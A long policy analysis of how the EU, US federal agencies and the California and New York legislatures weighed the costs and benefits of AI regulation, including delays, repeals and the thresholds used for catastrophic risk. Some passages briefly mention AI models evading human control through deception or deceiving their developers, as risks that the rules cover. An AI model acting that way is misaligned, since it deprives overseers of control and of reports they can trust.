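The staff document's two pages on how the changes affect the Act's original aims give no figure for the protection people lose while the rules are delayed. Officials accepted that the delay could "slightly" hold back the Act's benefits to society. They also accepted that it could postpone the protection of fundamental rights, but judged this proportionate because the rules might otherwise be impossible or extremely expensive to follow.

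They expected no change in safety, because the amendments would leave the list of covered systems and the requirements as they were. But that is also true of fundamental rights, where they admitted that a delay matters. A delay matters for safety too, because a requirement to test a medical device properly can't prevent injuries in the year before it applies.

The European Commission was less candid in the memorandum attached to the proposal. It said it did not expect the proposal to change the Act's effect on fundamental rights, and did not mention the delay in that passage. It added that simpler rules would bring "non-quantifiable benefits". The memorandum includes estimated savings and these further benefits, but no losses.

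Officials could have described the loss better without monetising it. For example, the high-risk list includes systems that judge whether people are creditworthy. The Commission could have estimated how many people would apply for credit through such systems during the 16-month delay, and how often the systems make mistakes that the rules would catch. The error rate would have been hard to find, but the number of applicants would at least have shown how many people the delay could affect.

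If there are no standards and some countries have no authority to enforce the rules, many companies might not comply properly even without a delay. The public would then lose little protection from postponing the rules. Companies would also save less, since a company that was going to ignore the rules saves nothing when they start later. The Commission assumed full compliance when it calculated the savings, but stressed how unworkable the rules were when it discussed the lost protection.

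Delay can also weaken future compliance. Consumer groups, some standards bodies and members of the public told the Commission that delay would discourage companies from investing in compliance. A company that prepared for August 2026 has spent money earlier than a competitor that waited. If companies learn to expect postponements, fewer will prepare for December 2027. The Commission reported this argument but did not include the effect in its estimates.

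### Whether there were alternatives to compare

The Commission's claim that it had no alternatives to compare is the weakest part of its defence. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for Parliament's research service, points out that the Commission's handbook requires an impact assessment whenever the Commission has a choice between alternatives and expects major effects. Under the 2016 agreement, proposals in the Commission's annual work programme should also normally have one, and the Commission had announced a set of such simplification laws in its programme for 2025.

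Interest groups and lawmakers soon put forward alternatives. A technology trade association wanted the rules to apply from fixed dates rather than dates that depended on the standards. The telecoms industry wanted a full year between the standards and the rules taking effect. The Council and Parliament's committees both chose fixed dates, and both wanted to restore a simpler form of registration. The Council wanted to give existing systems six months to start labelling AI-generated content, while the committees wanted three.

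The number of alternatives does not prove that a full assessment would have been worth doing. Some of the changes were technical, such as letting testing bodies file one application instead of two. But delaying the central part of the law by more than a year is a substantial choice, and so is ending a duty that the Commission itself valued at over €200m a year. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* criticises the wider package for making substantive changes "without a proper assessment of their potential impact". BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, also thought the proposals went far beyond "targeted modification".

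The Commission could have made a better argument by citing the lack of time. When it published the proposal, the high-risk rules were due to apply in less than nine months, and the new law took effect only six days before that August deadline. A full assessment would have required a public consultation of at least 12 weeks and a review by the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, so the deadline might well have passed before the law was changed. However, the Commission did not claim urgency for the Digital Omnibus on AI. It had done so for several other laws, and by then those had led to complaints.

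### The Ombudsman's inquiry

The European Ombudsman investigates complaints about EU institutions. On 25 November 2025, six days after the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared some earlier proposals, none of which concerned AI.

The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's compliance with 'Better Regulation' rules* (2025) covers three cases in which the Commission skipped an impact assessment and civil society groups complained. The first was a proposal to relax large companies' duties to check their supply chains for environmental harm and human rights abuses. It was part of the Omnibus I package, which is separate from the AI law. The second case covered two proposals against migrant smuggling, and the third a proposal to loosen environmental conditions for farmers.

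In its defence, the Commission said that its Better Regulation rules are tools to apply proportionately, not binding law, and that they expressly allow exceptions for political urgency. It said each case was urgent because European companies were losing competitiveness and would soon face demanding new duties, smuggling was changing quickly, and some of the farmers' protests had turned violent. It also argued that it had enough evidence, some of it from assessments of the original laws.

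Anjinho accepted that the Commission must sometimes act fast and needs discretion to decide when. But EU courts have held that when an institution publishes rules for itself, it limits its own discretion and must give good reasons for departing from those rules. She found that the Commission had never defined urgency, and had used the word so broadly that its leaders could apply it to anything. In the supply-chain case, the Commission had called simplification a "priority" in its own documents, which she noted is different from calling it urgent.

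The Commission also kept poor records. For the supply-chain proposal, it could produce only an email that asked for a staff document and gave no reason. It had no written record of the decision to skip an assessment in the other two cases. Its departments had less than 24 hours, from a Friday evening to Saturday, to comment on the supply-chain proposal. For the farming proposal, the Commission published the supporting analysis seven months after the law passed.

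The Ombudsman's finding concerns how the Commission made its decisions, so it doesn't show that these laws were mistaken. She did not judge whether the evidence for the laws was good enough, which she regarded as mainly a matter for Parliament and the Council. She also cannot overturn a law or force the Commission to follow her recommendations.

By the same standards, the Commission did better in some respects with the Digital Omnibus on AI. It published the staff document together with the proposal, gave a reason for not doing a full impact assessment, and ran an open call for evidence that drew 513 responses on the wider digital package. But the call lasted only four weeks and closed before anyone outside the Commission had seen the draft law. The Commission also relied heavily on an assessment from 2021. Anjinho wrote that the Commission should explain whether the results of old assessments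 still hold when it reuses them. For the AI law, the Commission used a small survey to update some of the cost estimates but did not update the benefits.

### New rules on urgency

In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission maintained that the three cases had been urgent, but promised to record and publicly explain its reasons for future exemptions. It also agreed to consider clearer criteria for urgency when it revised the Better Regulation rules.

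In April 2026 the European Commission published a policy paper with four factors that could make a proposal urgent. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026) lists them as an actual or expected crisis, the consequences of not acting at once, legal deadlines, and a "political context creating a need for urgent action". The Digital Omnibus on AI would probably have qualified because of legal deadlines. Almost any proposal with powerful enough supporters could qualify under the political factor.

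The complainants wanted to limit urgency to defined situations such as natural disasters and public health emergencies. They objected that the commissioner who grants exemptions is also responsible for simplification, so he might have to rule on his own proposals. They also wanted the documents that replace impact assessments to list missing information, which would have been especially useful for the AI law. The Digital Omnibus's table of savings would then have come with a note that nobody had estimated the cost of delayed protection.

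Anjinho closed the cases on 23 June 2026. She welcomed the Commission's promises but found them too general to judge, and still saw a risk that urgent law-making would become the EU's usual method. She was also concerned that the promise to keep records seemed to cover only exemptions requested by departments, because in the cases she had examined the instruction had come from the top of the Commission. The Commission was still revising its rules, and she said she would look at the matter again once it had finished.

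The April paper also introduced a category of "targeted initiatives", which adjust existing laws to make them work better without significantly changing their objectives. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board will make recommendations on these proposals, while continuing to issue formal opinions on major new laws and revisions. The details were still unclear in June, but the Commission described the Digital Omnibus on AI in terms very similar to this definition. A proposal to postpone a safety rule could easily fit the category, because a delay does not change the rule's objective.

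## US federal rules on frontier models and AI chips

Executive Order 12866, which President Bill Clinton signed in 1993, requires US agencies to weigh costs and benefits before they regulate. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) explains how to do this in its guidance document, Circular A-4.

Under this system, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, has written two rules on the most advanced AI. In September 2024 it proposed requiring frontier developers to report to it every quarter. In January 2025 it issued a rule restricting exports of AI chips and models. BIS seems never to have finalized the first rule. Two days before companies had to comply with the second, Commerce announced that it would not enforce it.

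### What Executive Order 12866 requires

Under Bill Clinton's order, an agency may adopt a rule only after "a reasoned determination" that its benefits justify its costs. Ronald Reagan's earlier order set a stricter test, requiring benefits to outweigh costs. Under Clinton's order, costs and benefits also include effects that are difficult to quantify but "essential to consider". An agency can therefore adopt a frontier AI rule without putting a dollar value on the catastrophe the rule might prevent, as long as it gives good reasons.

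The amount of work depends on how officials classify the rule. For any "significant" rule, the agency must give the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs some assessment of costs and benefits. It has to write a full regulatory impact analysis, with alternatives, only for rules in the top category. These are rules that would affect the economy by at least $100m a year, or do material harm to such things as jobs, the environment or public safety. (The figure was $200m between April 2023 and January 2025.)

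This classification works badly for catastrophic risk. A large expected benefit could put a cheap safety rule in the top category, but officials will not know about the benefit unless they have already estimated it. If they look only at the compliance costs, they will put the rule in the lower category and never do the analysis that might have shown the benefit.

OMB's *Circular No. A-4* (2023) states that the same duties apply when an agency repeals or weakens a rule. This matters for what later happened to the export rule.

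### The two versions of Circular A-4

OMB issued the circular in September 2003 and replaced it in November 2023. The new version applied to new proposals from March 2024, and BIS issued both of its rules while that version was in effect. In January 2025 Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14192, which told OMB to revoke the 2023 version and bring back the old one, so agencies now follow the 2003 text.

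| Subject | 2003 version (in force) | 2023 version (revoked) |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | No separate guidance | A footnote in the draft, on costs to future generations |
| Benefits without a price | Report them in other units or in words | The same |
| Main discount rate | 3% and 7% | 2% |
| Effects on later generations | An optional extra calculation at a lower rate | A rate that falls gradually over time |
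| Break-even analysis | Agencies should do one if unquantified effects are likely to matter | Agencies "may also consider" one |

The largest change was in the discount rate. At 2%, a $1 trillion loss fifty years from now has a present value of $372bn, compared with $228bn at 3% and $34bn at 7%. For a loss ten years away, moving from 3% to 2% raises the present value by about a tenth, which matters far less than the uncertainty about the loss's probability.

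The versions also differ on harm abroad. Under the 2003 text, agencies must focus on people in the United States and report effects elsewhere separately, while the 2023 text gave agencies more scope to consider global effects. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so an analysis of a worldwide catastrophe that counted only deaths in the United States would leave out most of the deaths.

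OMB gave nearly the same advice in both versions on benefits that officials cannot monetise. It warned that when a monetary total omits something important, the alternative with the largest monetary net benefit is not necessarily the best one. The 2003 text is, if anything, firmer about break-even analysis, which calculates how much risk a rule must remove to cover its costs.

The older text also requires a formal analysis of probabilities for any rule with effects of $1bn or more a year. This is sensible for a rule on air pollution, but an agency that wanted to regulate frontier AI on the basis of a large expected benefit would have to produce probabilities that nobody knows how to estimate well.

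### What the Institute for Law & AI asked for

OMB consulted the public on a draft of the 2023 version. In response, the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, welcomed the footnote on catastrophic risk but asked for much more (Winter, Van Ardsale and Frazier, 2023, *LawAI’s thoughts on proposed updates to U.S. federal benefit-cost analysis*).

The draft told agencies to look far enough ahead to cover all the "important" effects "likely" to result from a rule. A careful official could leave out a one-in-a-thousand catastrophe, because it is not likely in the ordinary sense. Winter and colleagues therefore first asked OMB to state that these words cover catastrophes with a very low probability. They also wanted every analysis to cover a minimum period, because people tend to underestimate rare disasters, especially distant ones.

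They also asked for more help with uncertainty. The draft suggested using several models instead of one, but mostly in a footnote. One method they recommended comes from climate science, where researchers describe a plausible chain of events in detail without first deciding how probable it is. For frontier AI, officials could trace the steps from the theft of a model to an attack and identify where a rule would help. This would not give them an expected value, but it would make the claim that a rule reduces risk easier to check.

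Irreversible harm was another concern. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it behaves, nobody can recall all the copies. The draft mentioned real options, meaning the value of being able to change course later, but Winter and colleagues thought agencies needed guidance on how to calculate it.

Winter and colleagues' most contentious proposal was a discount rate of zero for some irreversible losses. Officials discount future sums partly because money invested today grows. An extinct species can't be invested, so this reason for discounting its value doesn't apply. Winter and colleagues acknowledge the objection that a zero rate can justify endless delay. If a life saved next year counts as much as a life saved now, and money set aside earns a return that could save more lives, the calculation always favours waiting. The final circular kept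 the rate above zero.

Winter and colleagues also admired the British discount rate, which includes an allowance for the chance that a devastating event wipes out a policy's returns. But this allowance raises the rate, so the more likely a catastrophe is, the less future benefits count. That is unhelpful when assessing a rule meant to prevent a catastrophe, though it is reasonable for a bridge that might not survive one.

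Finally, they asked OMB to put any rule that might raise or lower catastrophic risk in the top category. This was probably their most useful request, because better guidance on discounting or uncertainty has no effect if the agency never does a full analysis. BIS, for example, did not do one for its reporting proposal.

Even this would not have helped when an agency proposes nothing. To address that problem, Phillips-Robins suggested in 2022 an executive order under which agencies would send the White House a yearly plan on the catastrophic risks in their field. Each plan would include expert estimates of the probability and size of the harms, and ideas for reducing them. According to Phillips-Robins, no public regulatory assessment had at that time tried to value the regulation of misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend.

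### The 2024 reporting proposal

Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required the Commerce Department to collect information from developers of powerful models. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent some of them a compulsory survey in January 2024, and in September it proposed requiring regular reports (Federal Register, 2024).

A company would have to report if it trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, or planned to do so within six months. It would also have to report if it acquired a computing cluster that could perform more than 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, a cluster of that size would reach the training threshold in about 12 days.

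The company would first notify BIS by email. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. The questions would cover:

- how the company protected its training runs from attack
- who owned the model's weights, and how they were protected from theft
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous
- any other matter of safety or national security

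A company that stopped these activities would still have to confirm this to BIS for seven more quarters. BIS would keep the answers confidential. The proposal would not have required developers to change a model or delay its release.

The BIS proposal covered models that could help non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, support powerful cyber attacks, or evade human control through deception. BIS also wanted to know about any sign that a model could copy itself. The EU's 2021 assessment had left out these dangers.

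### Why BIS relied on a defence law

BIS based the proposal on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president make sure that American industry can supply the armed forces. The law includes a power to demand information from companies. BIS therefore had to explain why officials responsible for military supply needed to know about AI safety tests.

The argument began with the uses of AI in military equipment, signals intelligence and cyber defence. Defence companies would need the best models to stay competitive, so the government had to know who was building them. It also had to know whether the models were reliable, since a failure in a weapon could kill someone, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. Finally, foreign governments or terrorists might use the same models against the United States, so the defence industry had to prepare.

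Each step is reasonable, and the last covers much of what people mean by catastrophic AI risk. But the law affected how BIS presented the benefits, much as the single market had in Brussels. The agency described the proposal's main benefit as better information about the defence industry. The proposal would reduce the chance of catastrophe only if officials later learned something from the reports and acted on it.

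### What BIS estimated

BIS expected the reports to take the new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year, or about two and a half full-time jobs. It thought that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". If there were 15, each would spend an average of about 333 hours a year.

The notice did not give a cost in dollars. BIS planned to collect the reports under an existing approval for its industry surveys, and said the extra hours did not require a change to that approval's cost estimate. At an assumed $150 an hour, the total would be $750,000 a year, or $50,000 for each of 15 companies, which is very little for a company that can afford to train such a model.

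The proposed rule could also impose costs other than staff time. BIS acknowledged that the information would be extremely sensitive and asked for advice on how to store it, but did not estimate what a leak might cost. Omaar, writing for the Center for Data Innovation in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected that thresholds based on computing power could burden open-source projects and still miss some high-performing models. Missing such models would reduce the rule's benefits, because the reports give officials a false picture if dangerous models can fall below the threshold.

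BIS did not estimate the benefits or compare alternatives, although it invited comments on the thresholds and on other ways to get the information in time. It classed the proposal as significant but did not place it in the top category, so it probably did not have to write a full analysis.

A short break-even analysis would have been easy and would probably have helped BIS. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, a reporting rule that costs $750,000 a year would more than pay for itself by lowering the yearly probability by one in a million. Explaining how a report could lower the probability at all would have been harder. BIS could have listed the decisions that might change if a company reported an alarming test result, such as whether to pay for new defences against a biological attack, and said who had the power to make them. That list would have shown whether the information was worth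 having, without requiring BIS to estimate any probabilities.

### The Diffusion rule

BIS issued the second rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a week before Biden left office. The Diffusion rule, as it is usually called, extended existing controls on advanced chips to the whole world and introduced the first controls on the weights of the most capable models. The weight controls applied only to models whose developers kept the weights private.

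The rule divided countries into three groups. Companies in 18 close allies could buy chips fairly freely. China and other countries under an American arms embargo could buy almost none. Most countries were in between, and sales to them required licences and were limited in quantity. An exception for small orders let one customer receive the equivalent of about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips a year without a licence.

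The rule's conditions covered more than the number of chips. BIS (2025) required buyers using the exception for allies to certify that they would not pass the chips on to companies from other countries without permission. These buyers also could not rent the chips to such companies for training a controlled model. American cloud companies had to ask some foreign customers whether they planned to take a trained model abroad. The rule also set new security requirements for storing advanced chips, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

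BIS justified these controls qualitatively. It cited US intelligence officials, who thought AI could make weapons of mass destruction easier to develop and could support cyber attacks and mass surveillance. It gave the example of a model trained on chemical or biological data that helps a non-expert solve problems in making a weapon. It also described the benefits of AI when trusted parties use it, including better access to healthcare and education.

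The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) added a commercial aim, that "the world's AI runs on American rails". This conflicts with the first aim, because a lower cap on the chips a third country can buy makes it harder for an enemy to obtain them through that country, but also gives the country a reason to buy from someone else. If enough countries do, the United States loses the sales and its influence over how they use AI.

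Officials could usefully have compared three or four possible limits without estimating the probability of a catastrophe. For each limit, they could have estimated how many sales American companies would lose, how many countries would need licences, and how large a model a buyer could train with the chips it was allowed. But the official record from BIS (2025) lists no supporting documents for the rule, such as a separate impact analysis, so any estimates would have to be in the rule's 41 pages.

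### What the security exemptions cover

BIS issued the Diffusion rule as an interim final rule, which is legally binding at once, and took public comments only afterwards. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows this because it exempts export controls from the ordinary duty to publish a proposal first. The general law on rulemaking has a similar exception for military and foreign affairs. An agency that doesn't have to publish a proposal also doesn't have to study the effects on small businesses.

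These exemptions do not remove the duty under Executive Order 12866 to weigh costs and benefits. The order exempts military and foreign affairs rules, but not rules on the export of non-defence goods such as commercial AI chips. The official record lists the Diffusion rule as significant under the order, so the White House could review it like any other significant rule.

The duty to analyze a rule is weak in practice because nobody outside the government can enforce it. The order gives the public no right to sue over a poor analysis, and the 2018 law blocks most court challenges to export controls. When a rule is issued without first being proposed, companies and researchers cannot point out errors before it becomes law. That leaves only review by the White House, which in this case wanted the rule.

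The usual argument for the exemption is that buyers would stockpile chips during a comment period. Another is that some of the evidence for an export control is secret. Both arguments have some force, but the first is weaker for the Diffusion rule, because BIS gave companies four months to study the rule and comment on it before they had to comply with most of it. Buyers could have stockpiled chips just as easily during those months.

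Agencies can analyze the costs and benefits of a rule even when its purpose is security. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, BIS prepared a cost-benefit analysis for its connected vehicles rule, which restricts Chinese and Russian technology in cars that communicate with outside networks. BIS published that rule in the same week as the Diffusion rule, but under a different law and after a public proposal.

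### How the government dropped both rules

Trump revoked Biden's order on AI on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. BIS had written the reporting proposal to carry out that order, and does not appear to have taken it further. The Defense Production Act did not change, so BIS could have continued if the new administration had wanted the information. Since a proposal has no legal force, officials could abandon it without doing an impact assessment.

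The Diffusion rule was already law, so repealing it properly would have required another rule. Instead, Commerce said in a May 2025 press release that it had told its staff not to enforce the rule and would replace it later. The department called the policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive". It does not appear to have published any assessment of what the change would save companies or what protection it would remove.

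Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the press release was itself a rule that Commerce should have sent to Congress. Commerce argued that the release was only the first step towards a repeal and merely told the public how officials would use their discretion. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, a decision of 12 May 2026, GAO agreed that the repeal was not final. But it found that the promise not to enforce was final, because it applied to every company and Commerce had not presented it as a draft or asked for comments. The promise therefore counted as a rule, and Commerce should have submitted it to Congress.

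GAO considered only whether Congress should have had a chance to vote, not whether the policy was wise, and it cannot make Commerce enforce anything. In May 2026, the Diffusion rule was still in the federal regulations, a year after Commerce had stopped enforcing it. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the rule remained legally in effect, which left companies to decide how much risk to take by ignoring it.

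By then, Commerce had started on a replacement. In February 2026, BIS sent the White House a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation", according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026). In its published agenda, the government planned to repeal "portions" of the Diffusion rule and replace them with a more streamlined system. It listed the change as "Other Significant", which is below the top category, so even a formal repeal might come without a full analysis.

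Commerce could drop the Diffusion rule without a detailed rebuttal partly because BIS had defended it only in general terms. If BIS had published estimates of lost sales and a careful description of how the limits would slow an enemy, the new administration might still have dropped the rule, but it would have had to dispute that analysis or explain why it no longer mattered.

### A voluntary accord

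Between then and early October 2026, no federal agency appears to have proposed a binding safety rule for frontier developers. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary and has no legal force.

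Executive Order 12866 does not apply to a voluntary agreement, so no agency had to compare the accord with a binding rule or with doing nothing. The accord could still change the baseline for assessing a later law that requires outside auditors. Officials would then have to estimate how long the companies would keep an unenforceable promise.

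## US state laws on frontier AI

Some states wrote binding laws, while the federal government settled for a voluntary accord. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law that December, and an amended version applies from January 2027. Illinois's measure is SB 315.

Federal agencies' duty to weigh costs and benefits did not apply to these measures because state legislatures wrote them. California lawmakers received one kind of analysis that described the dangers of AI and another that estimated the cost to the state budget. Neither compared the law's costs with its benefits.

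### What California and New York require

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. When it releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also report serious incidents to the state and must not punish employees who report dangers.

California's SB 53 sets no safety standard, but it requires companies to explain whether and how they manage the risks. The main policy analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), calls this "a very light-touch approach".

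New York passed its own bill, then amended it to match California's law more closely, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The two laws now differ mainly in how quickly companies must report, how much they can be fined, and who pays for enforcement.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) |
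|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | The same |
| Developers with the fullest duties | Annual revenue above $500m | The same |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1bn of property damage | The same |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1m | $1m, then $3m for each later violation |
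| Who pays to run the system | The state | Large developers |

### Whose costs the analysts counted

The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) covers the bill's July 2025 draft. California's Department of Justice expected to spend $1.1m in the first year and $2m a year after that on eight staff and some consultants. Another agency needed $2.5m to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers. The committee also noted that a courtroom costs about $1,000 an hour to run.

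It did not estimate what developers would spend. The bill at that point would have required each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030. This was probably one of the bill's more expensive requirements, but the state would not have paid the auditors' fees.

In September, lawmakers moved responsibility for incident reports from the Department of Justice to the Office of Emergency Services. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) gives a final estimate of that office's costs in the "low millions of dollars annually". The Department of Technology might need hundreds of thousands of dollars a year to review the law's definitions. The analysis still gave no figure for companies' costs or for the harm the law might prevent.

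By design, the California Senate's appropriations committee does not look at policy. Its chair, Anna Caballero, explained at a hearing that it looks only at "what is it going to cost the state to implement", according to a transcript published by CalMatters. That is a reasonable question for a budget committee, but nobody else in the legislature had the job of estimating the other costs or the benefits.

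A fiscal analysis can also make a law look cheaper if the law shifts costs from the state to someone else. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* provides that the Department of Financial Services will charge large developers for the cost of running the RAISE Act. If, for example, the new office cost $4m a year and ten developers split the bill equally, each would pay $400,000 and the state would pay nothing. If California adopted the same arrangement, most of the costs in its fiscal analysis would disappear, although society would spend just as much.

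Illinois's Fiscal Note Act calls for estimates of how bills would change state spending and revenue, so a fiscal note on SB 315 would likewise not have to cover developers' costs or the value of preventing a catastrophe.

### How California described the danger

The privacy committee's analysis is much more informative about catastrophic risk than the EU's 2021 assessment. It describes an exercise at MIT in which students without specialist training used chatbots to look for viruses that could cause a pandemic. Within an hour they had four candidates and advice on how to make them. In another experiment, researchers made an AI system for designing drugs favour toxic molecules, and it generated 40,000 potential chemical weapons in six hours.

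These examples show that AI can help with some steps towards a weapon, but not that the students could have made a virus or that anyone could have produced and used the chemicals. The committee wrote that AI might enable untrained people to make biological weapons "at least in theory". It also reported that experts disagree considerably about the danger from AI systems that deceive people or escape human control.

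In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required safety measures before training and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but wanted a law informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He then appointed a group of experts, whose June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53.

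The experts advised lawmakers to concentrate on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do with older tools such as search engines. This is close to a baseline in an impact assessment. Both laws now include it, so if a model gives someone information that is already public in much the same form, the resulting danger does not count as catastrophic risk. But nobody used this test to estimate how much harm SB 53 would prevent.

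Even a rough estimate of this kind would have been useful when lawmakers weakened the bill. According to the privacy committee, they removed the independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10m to $1m, and raised the revenue threshold for the fullest duties from $100m to $500m "to address opposition concerns". The committee's analysis does not estimate how much companies would save or how much protection the public would lose from any of these changes. Officials could at least have counted the developers with revenues between $100m and $500m and asked audit firms what they would charge.

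Lawmakers also made future assessments harder by narrowing some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. If a thief steals a model's weights, the developer has to report it as a critical safety incident only if the theft kills or injures someone. (A model's deception of its developer can count without an injury if it clearly raises the risk of catastrophe.) Thefts that hurt nobody are near misses, which analysts depend on to estimate the probability of disasters that have not happened yet. Companies would probably have been reluctant to report these thefts, but the state has still given up some of the best evidence it could have collected.

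### What a threshold of 50 deaths decides

Both laws define catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to a single incident above the threshold. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

A threshold like this tells developers which dangers to cover in their frameworks. It doesn't tell them how much to spend on prevention, because it treats every harm above the line alike and ignores every harm below it. Take three invented risks, and value each expected death at $10m:

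- A one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an attack that kills 60 people has an expected cost of $600,000 a year.
- A one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an attack that kills a million people has an expected cost of $10bn a year.
- Ten separate accidents every year that kill 40 people each cost $4bn a year.

The first two are above the threshold and the third is not, even though the third is thousands of times worse than the first. A cost-benefit analysis would justify spending far more on the second than on the first, but the law requires the same kind of paperwork for both. The word "material" presumably excludes risks that are too unlikely, but neither law gives a minimum probability, so each developer must decide whether a one-in-a-thousand risk is material.

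The threshold is unlikely to come from a careful calculation of what a life is worth. If 50 deaths are equivalent to $1bn of damage, each death is valued at $20m, about twice the value of a statistical life that US agencies use. But the laws count serious injuries in the same way as deaths, and no agency values them equally. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 set the threshold at 100 people killed or injured, or $1bn in damage, as ASIS International's *New York's RAISE Act Would Require Security Protocols from Leading AI Developers* reported. The amended version halved the number of people and kept the $1bn, presumably to match California.

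The numbers in SB 53's definition look more like the categories that governments use to plan for disasters. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that the definition is consistent with the most severe category in China's relief plan for natural disasters. Such categories help officials decide how to respond to a disaster, but not how much to spend on preventing one.

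### An agency rule that did need an assessment

California requires much more analysis when an agency, rather than the legislature, makes the rules. An agency must write a standardised regulatory impact assessment for any rule with an economic impact above $50m in a year. The assessment must cover statewide costs and benefits and compare alternatives.

The California Privacy Protection Agency had to write an impact assessment for a package of rules on automated decisions, privacy risk assessments and cybersecurity audits. The automated-decision rules cover systems that help decide matters such as who gets a job or a loan, so they deal with everyday harms, not catastrophes. In 2024 the agency estimated that the whole package would cost businesses about $3.5bn in the first year and bring benefits of about $1.5bn that year, rising to about $66bn a year by 2036.

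The package therefore seemed well worth its cost in the long run, but the benefits that the agency monetised came from preventing cybercrime. Those benefits justify cybersecurity audits and have little to do with automated decisions. The agency described the gains from fairer decisions mostly in words. If it had assessed the automated-decision rules separately, it would have found a large cost and almost no monetised benefit, much like the EU's high-risk rules.

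Businesses objected to the cost, and Newsom urged the agency to reconsider. In May 2025 the agency narrowed the automated-decision rules to systems that replace or nearly replace human judgment, and dropped the provisions on behavioural advertising. Staff cut their estimate of the first-year cost of these rules from $834m to $143m, and expected that about 90% of the businesses originally covered would no longer be subject to them. The agency adopted the final package in July 2025, and the duties on automated decisions start in January 2027.

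The assessment at least gave both sides something specific to argue about. The changes reduced the first-year cost by 83%, but the agency had no figure for the benefits of fairer decisions, so nobody could say whether the benefits also fell by 83% or by only a tenth. Lawmakers who weakened SB 53 a few months later had no figure for either costs or benefits.

### Whether future rules will need one

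California has largely avoided the question of how to value catastrophic risks for SB 53. Earlier drafts let the Attorney General change the definition of a large developer by regulation. A new definition that covered many more companies might have cost more than $50m, which would have required an assessment. Under the final law, the Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions each year from 2027, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them. The legislature can adopt them without an assessment, just as it passed SB 53 without one.

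The Office of Emergency Services can still make regulations, but mainly to let companies follow an equivalent federal reporting standard instead of the state's. Such regulations seem very unlikely to cost anyone $50m.

New York has given its regulator more power. The new office in the Department of Financial Services may adopt whatever rules it needs to carry out the RAISE Act, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the department, which has regulated cybersecurity for almost a decade, may try to become a leading AI regulator as well.

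New York's general rulemaking law normally requires an agency to publish a regulatory impact statement with a proposed rule. The statement must estimate the costs to regulated companies and to government, explain the need for the rule and its benefits, and discuss alternatives, but it does not have to monetise the benefits. Any major rule under the RAISE Act should therefore come with an estimate of developers' costs, which the fiscal analyses of SB 53 lacked. The statement could still describe the reduction in catastrophic risk only in words.

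In Illinois, the legislative committee that reviews agency rules can ask for an analysis of their economic and budgetary effects. If an agency writes rules under SB 315, the public might not see such an analysis unless the committee asks for one.

### The dispute over innovation

Critics of state AI laws argue that all these documents omit the largest cost. A paper from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes it as the opportunity cost of products and discoveries that never appear because regulation discouraged them. The paper cites forecasts that AI could raise global GDP by 2–10% within a few years.

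If AI eventually added 2% to a $30 trillion economy, the gain would be $600bn a year, and a law that delayed that gain by even one week would cost about $11.5bn. That is thousands of times what California expects to spend on enforcing SB 53.

The argument is strongest against laws that make companies wait for permission. The Cato paper focuses on broader state laws, especially Colorado's, which it describes as prohibiting innovations until someone has shown they are safe. *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, a coalition letter published by the R Street Institute, made a similar complaint about the original RAISE bill. Under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, however, a developer can publish its report on the day it releases the model and doesn't need anyone's approval. Neither law builds in a delay, though both could still slow a company down.

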